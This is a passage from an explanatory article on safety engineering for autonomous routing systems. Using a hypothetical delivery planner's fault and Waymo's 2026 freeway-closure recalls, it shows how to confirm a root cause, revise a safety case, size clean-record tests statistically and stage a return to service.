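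Engineers have found the cause when they can produce the fault on demand. Here, they can add the new field to an old closure notice and watch the planner send a vehicle through the closure. They also have to explain why the checker missed the fault. Without a known cause, the company could mistake a lull for a successful repair, for example in a week when the city has no partial street closures. Until engineers find the cause, the planner should return only to districts where the fault never appeared, if at all.

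The company needs to revise the safety case for release 4.3. The evidence for claim 5 came from release 4.2 and may not hold for the new release. Claim 4, that the checker rejects every plan that breaks its rules, stayed true throughout the fault because no rule covered partial closures. The company should add a claim that the planner and the checker correctly interpret every kind of notice the city issues, and use any unfamiliar field in a notice as the indicator. It also needs a new baseline for rejections because the checker has a new rule.

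Before approving the planner's return, the safety manager should see the raw test results and choose some of the test cases, because an engineer who has spent a week on a repair will naturally test for the fault as they understand it.

Each condition should describe a result. "Every vehicle has the new software" is easy to confirm, but it can be true even if the software doesn't work. In 2026, Waymo's robotaxis were subject to three different conditions for returning to freeways, and only the last required a result.

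### Waymo's return to the freeway

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote for NHTSA, describes cars in Phoenix driving past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until it had introduced operational measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures and their response to them.

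On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes with active construction. SFist (2026) quotes a passenger who wrote that the car sped up among construction trucks while police chased it. The next day, the committee restricted freeway driving again, this time until Waymo had identified and addressed the root causes. On 8 June, the company's Safety Board decided to recall the software on 3,871 vehicles.

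The first version of the recall report, which NHTSA received on 17 June, only outlined the remedy, but the amended version of 2 July gives more detail. From 16 June, Waymo installed software that recognises freeway construction zones better, gives them priority over other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned roadworks and let remote staff help more if a car entered a zone. It described the defect as giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone, but the report doesn't identify which of these two faults each car had.

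Sources differ on when Waymo's cars returned to freeways. According to the recall report, Waymo began to resume freeway operations on 25 June and finished updating the fleet on 29 June. But Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) dates the return to 29 July, in Phoenix, with other cities to follow. The cars probably first used freeways without members of the public on board, although the recall report doesn't specify who was in them.

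Waymo staged the public return by city and by rider, and passengers had to join an "interest list" and wait for approval. It did not leave more hazardous areas for a later stage. In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Waymo Returns to Freeways After Recall*, the company said it was resuming freeway operations across its whole service area, "including areas with construction".

According to a second recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), eight more cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. They presumably include three that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. On 6 November Waymo changed its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that a construction crew had closed with cones.

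California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had offered these trips in five of its 13 operating areas. On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). At the end of November, the only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways while Waymo worked on a better one.

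Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that, to lift the ban, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. This condition is based on results, but "reliably" leaves room for dispute over when Waymo has met it. Emergency vehicles may be on the list because on 6 November a Waymo car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. Dnistran, in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*, calls that incident unrelated to the ban, but Potter reports that the department cited it.

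The June repair didn't remove the hazard, but it may have made entries rarer. Outsiders can't tell, because they don't know how many freeway closures the cars passed correctly before and after the repair. SFist quotes Waymo's statement in May that its cars safely navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, the 11 entries in the 40 days from 1 October would be about 1 for every 36,000 zones navigated. But that count includes zones on city streets. If only one zone in 20 was on a freeway, the rate there would be about 1 in 1,800.

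Problems also recurred after two of Waymo's other repairs. In December 2025, Waymo reported that every affected car had new software to stop it from driving past school buses with flashing red lights, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). NHTSA opened an inquiry into that repair in November 2026, and most of the violations happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. By 20 April 2026, Waymo had also updated its maps and tightened its weather limits as an interim remedy for flooding (NHTSA, 2026). In May, an empty robotaxi stopped in flood water in Atlanta, according to KJZZ's *After a 2-month pause for updates, Waymos gradually return to Phoenix freeways* (2026).

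### How a safer fleet can be an imminent hazard

Waymo says its cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over 270 million driverless miles. Sataua (2026) contrasts this figure with the regulator's finding in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*, but the figure and the finding can both be true.

Waymo's figure is an average over all its miles, and a small, dangerous share of those miles hardly changes it. Suppose human drivers have injury crashes at the same rate everywhere. Robotaxis have 84% fewer on 999 miles out of 1,000, but 20 times as many on the remaining mile, which runs past freeway roadworks. Their overall rate, as a fraction of the human rate, is:

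0.999 × 0.16 + 0.001 × 20 = 0.18

They would still have 82% fewer injury crashes overall.

The figure is also a lagging metric, so the 11 autumn entries would not make it worse, since none led to a collision. The lack of collisions is weak evidence that the entries were harmless. If one entry in five caused a collision, 11 in a row without one would still happen about 9% of the time. The 270 million miles also end in June, before the autumn entries. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes to its software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from older miles.

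Waymo's defenders could object that a ban makes travel more dangerous by sending riders back to human drivers. Gizmodo found riders who said they had switched to services such as Uber during the first suspension. The objection would be strong if Waymo's cars were also safer than human drivers on freeways, but an average over all roads can't establish that. The objection also ignores the construction workers, who face the extra risk even though they aren't passengers. California's restriction is easier to defend than a full suspension would have been, because it barred Waymo from freeways but let it keep operating on other streets.

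### What a clean record can prove

The obvious way to test a repair is to run the planner and wait for closed-road entries. If the planner's true rate is *p* entries per plan, and plans are independent, the chance of *n* plans without an entry is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, the company needs a run so long that a planner at that rate would complete it without an entry only 5% of the time:

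*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

For a rate of 1 in 100,000, the company would need 300,000 plans without an entry. That would take 30 days at full volume, or 120 days at a quarter of that volume.

A planner restored to its old rate would pass this test only 5% of the time, because it averages 3 entries in 300,000 plans. A planner with half the old rate would pass 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of it 74%. If the company allowed one entry, it would need about 474,000 plans to reach the same confidence, and a planner at the old rate would still pass only 5% of the time, because both versions of the test are designed to reject that rate.

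The company can get a faster answer by asking whether the fault is still there.

| Rate to rule out | Plans without an entry | Days at full volume | Days at a quarter | Chance that a planner at its old rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (the faulty planner) | 30,000 | 3 | 12 | 74% |
| 1 in 50,000 (twice the old rate) | 150,000 | 15 | 60 | 22% |
| 1 in 100,000 (the old rate) | 300,000 | 30 | 120 | 5% |

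Live operation can therefore show within days that a repair has failed badly, but it would take months to show that the planner is as safe as the company claims. Even the first row holds only if the streets are as difficult as before, so the company should also count the partial closures the planner has had to avoid.

### What other tests must supply

*Replay* means running stored orders and closures through the repaired planner. It can concentrate on the dangerous cases, which are rare in live operation. The fault added about 9 closed-road entries per 100,000 plans. If the planner failed every time its route met a partial closure, routes met one about 9 times per 100,000 plans. If release 4.3 passes 300 varied cases of this kind without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1 in 100, so the old fault would add fewer than 0.09 entries per 100,000 plans. Showing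 this in live operation would take more than 3 million plans without such an entry, or about 11 months at full volume.

If the 300 cases are all copies of the original eight with different street names, this result shows only that the engineers fixed those eight. The company needs to include closures that begin after a vehicle has left, overlap with others, end early or reach the planner late. A second team should write some of these cases and keep them from the engineers who make the repair. A test built from Waymo's April events would have covered cars that missed a ramp sign, but not the cars that drove between cones in May.

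Replay can also mislead because the recorded conditions don't change in response to the planner's decisions. If release 4.3 sends a vehicle down a different street, the stored data may not show whether a lorry was blocking that street or how any delay would have affected later orders.

A simulation can react, so it has to supply evidence on how the planner, the checker and the vehicles work together in unrecorded situations, such as a dozen partial closures in a storm. But the same engineers often build both the repair and the simulated world. If they believe that every partial closure uses the new field, their simulated feed will use it too, and the planner will pass even if city staff sometimes type the details into a free-text note. The company should first run the faulty release in the simulator. If the simulated vehicles don't enter closed roads, success with the repaired release is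 little evidence that the repair works.

To get an early warning after the planner returns to service, the company should watch leading metrics that changed during the fault. Rejections stayed near 20 a day throughout the fault, so the same number after the return wouldn't show that the repair worked. A better metric is the number of vehicles that have to stop at a barrier on a street their plan treated as open. Suppose it rose from 4 a day to 15 during the fault. At a quarter of normal volume, the company should see about 3 such stops in three days if the repair works, and about 11 if it doesn't.

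### Return in stages

California requires new driverless cars to enter service in stages. Companies must test with a safety driver and then without one before applying to deploy, and light vehicles must cover at least 50,000 miles in each test phase (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). A minimum distance keeps a company from rushing, but it proves little about rare failures. Even 50,000 miles without a particular failure would show only that it occurs less often than about once in 17,000 miles.

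The delivery company can run the planner first in shadow mode and then in three live stages. The table assumes that 20 rejections a day is still normal for release 4.3 at full volume.

| Stage | Plans a day | Length | Share of normal deliveries | Daily rejections that trigger a review | Closed-road entries that end the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter volume | 2,500 | 12 days | 70% | 10 | 2 |
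| Half volume | 5,000 | 24 days | 80% | 17 | 4 |
| Full volume | 10,000 | 15 days | 100% | 29 | 5 |

The fixed routes handle some of the deliveries during the first two stages, and the company loses a total of 8.4 days' worth of deliveries over that period. Staying at a quarter of normal volume for 120 days would raise the loss to 36 days' worth.

The limits have to change with the volume. At a quarter of the normal volume, a healthy planner averages 5 rejections a day, so with the usual limit of 34, the rate could increase sixfold without triggering an alert on most days. The limits in the table are also tighter than usual, and each gives a false alarm about once a month. The company can tolerate that for 51 days, because a fault is more likely just after a repair.

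In the first stage, a planner with its old rate of closed-road entries has a 4% chance of reaching two, and one that still has the fault has an 80% chance. Lower volume leaves fewer vehicles at risk while someone decides what to do, but the company still needs the same number of plans to find a fault. When the company ends a stage early, it pauses the planner again.

If the repaired fault causes even one entry, the current stage ends at once. The company investigates any other entry and counts it towards the limit. The safety reviewer should decide whether the fault caused an entry, because the planner team will be tempted to call every entry unrelated.

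The first stage should include at least one district with partial closures. Quiet districts with no roadworks are safer, but a planner could spend 12 days there without encountering a partial closure. The company can have someone check in person that the barriers match the feed. It shouldn't rely on the planner to avoid partial closures, since the planner may still fail to recognise them. Waymo's change of 6 November was meant to keep its cars away from closed lanes, but three cars drove into closed lanes within three days.
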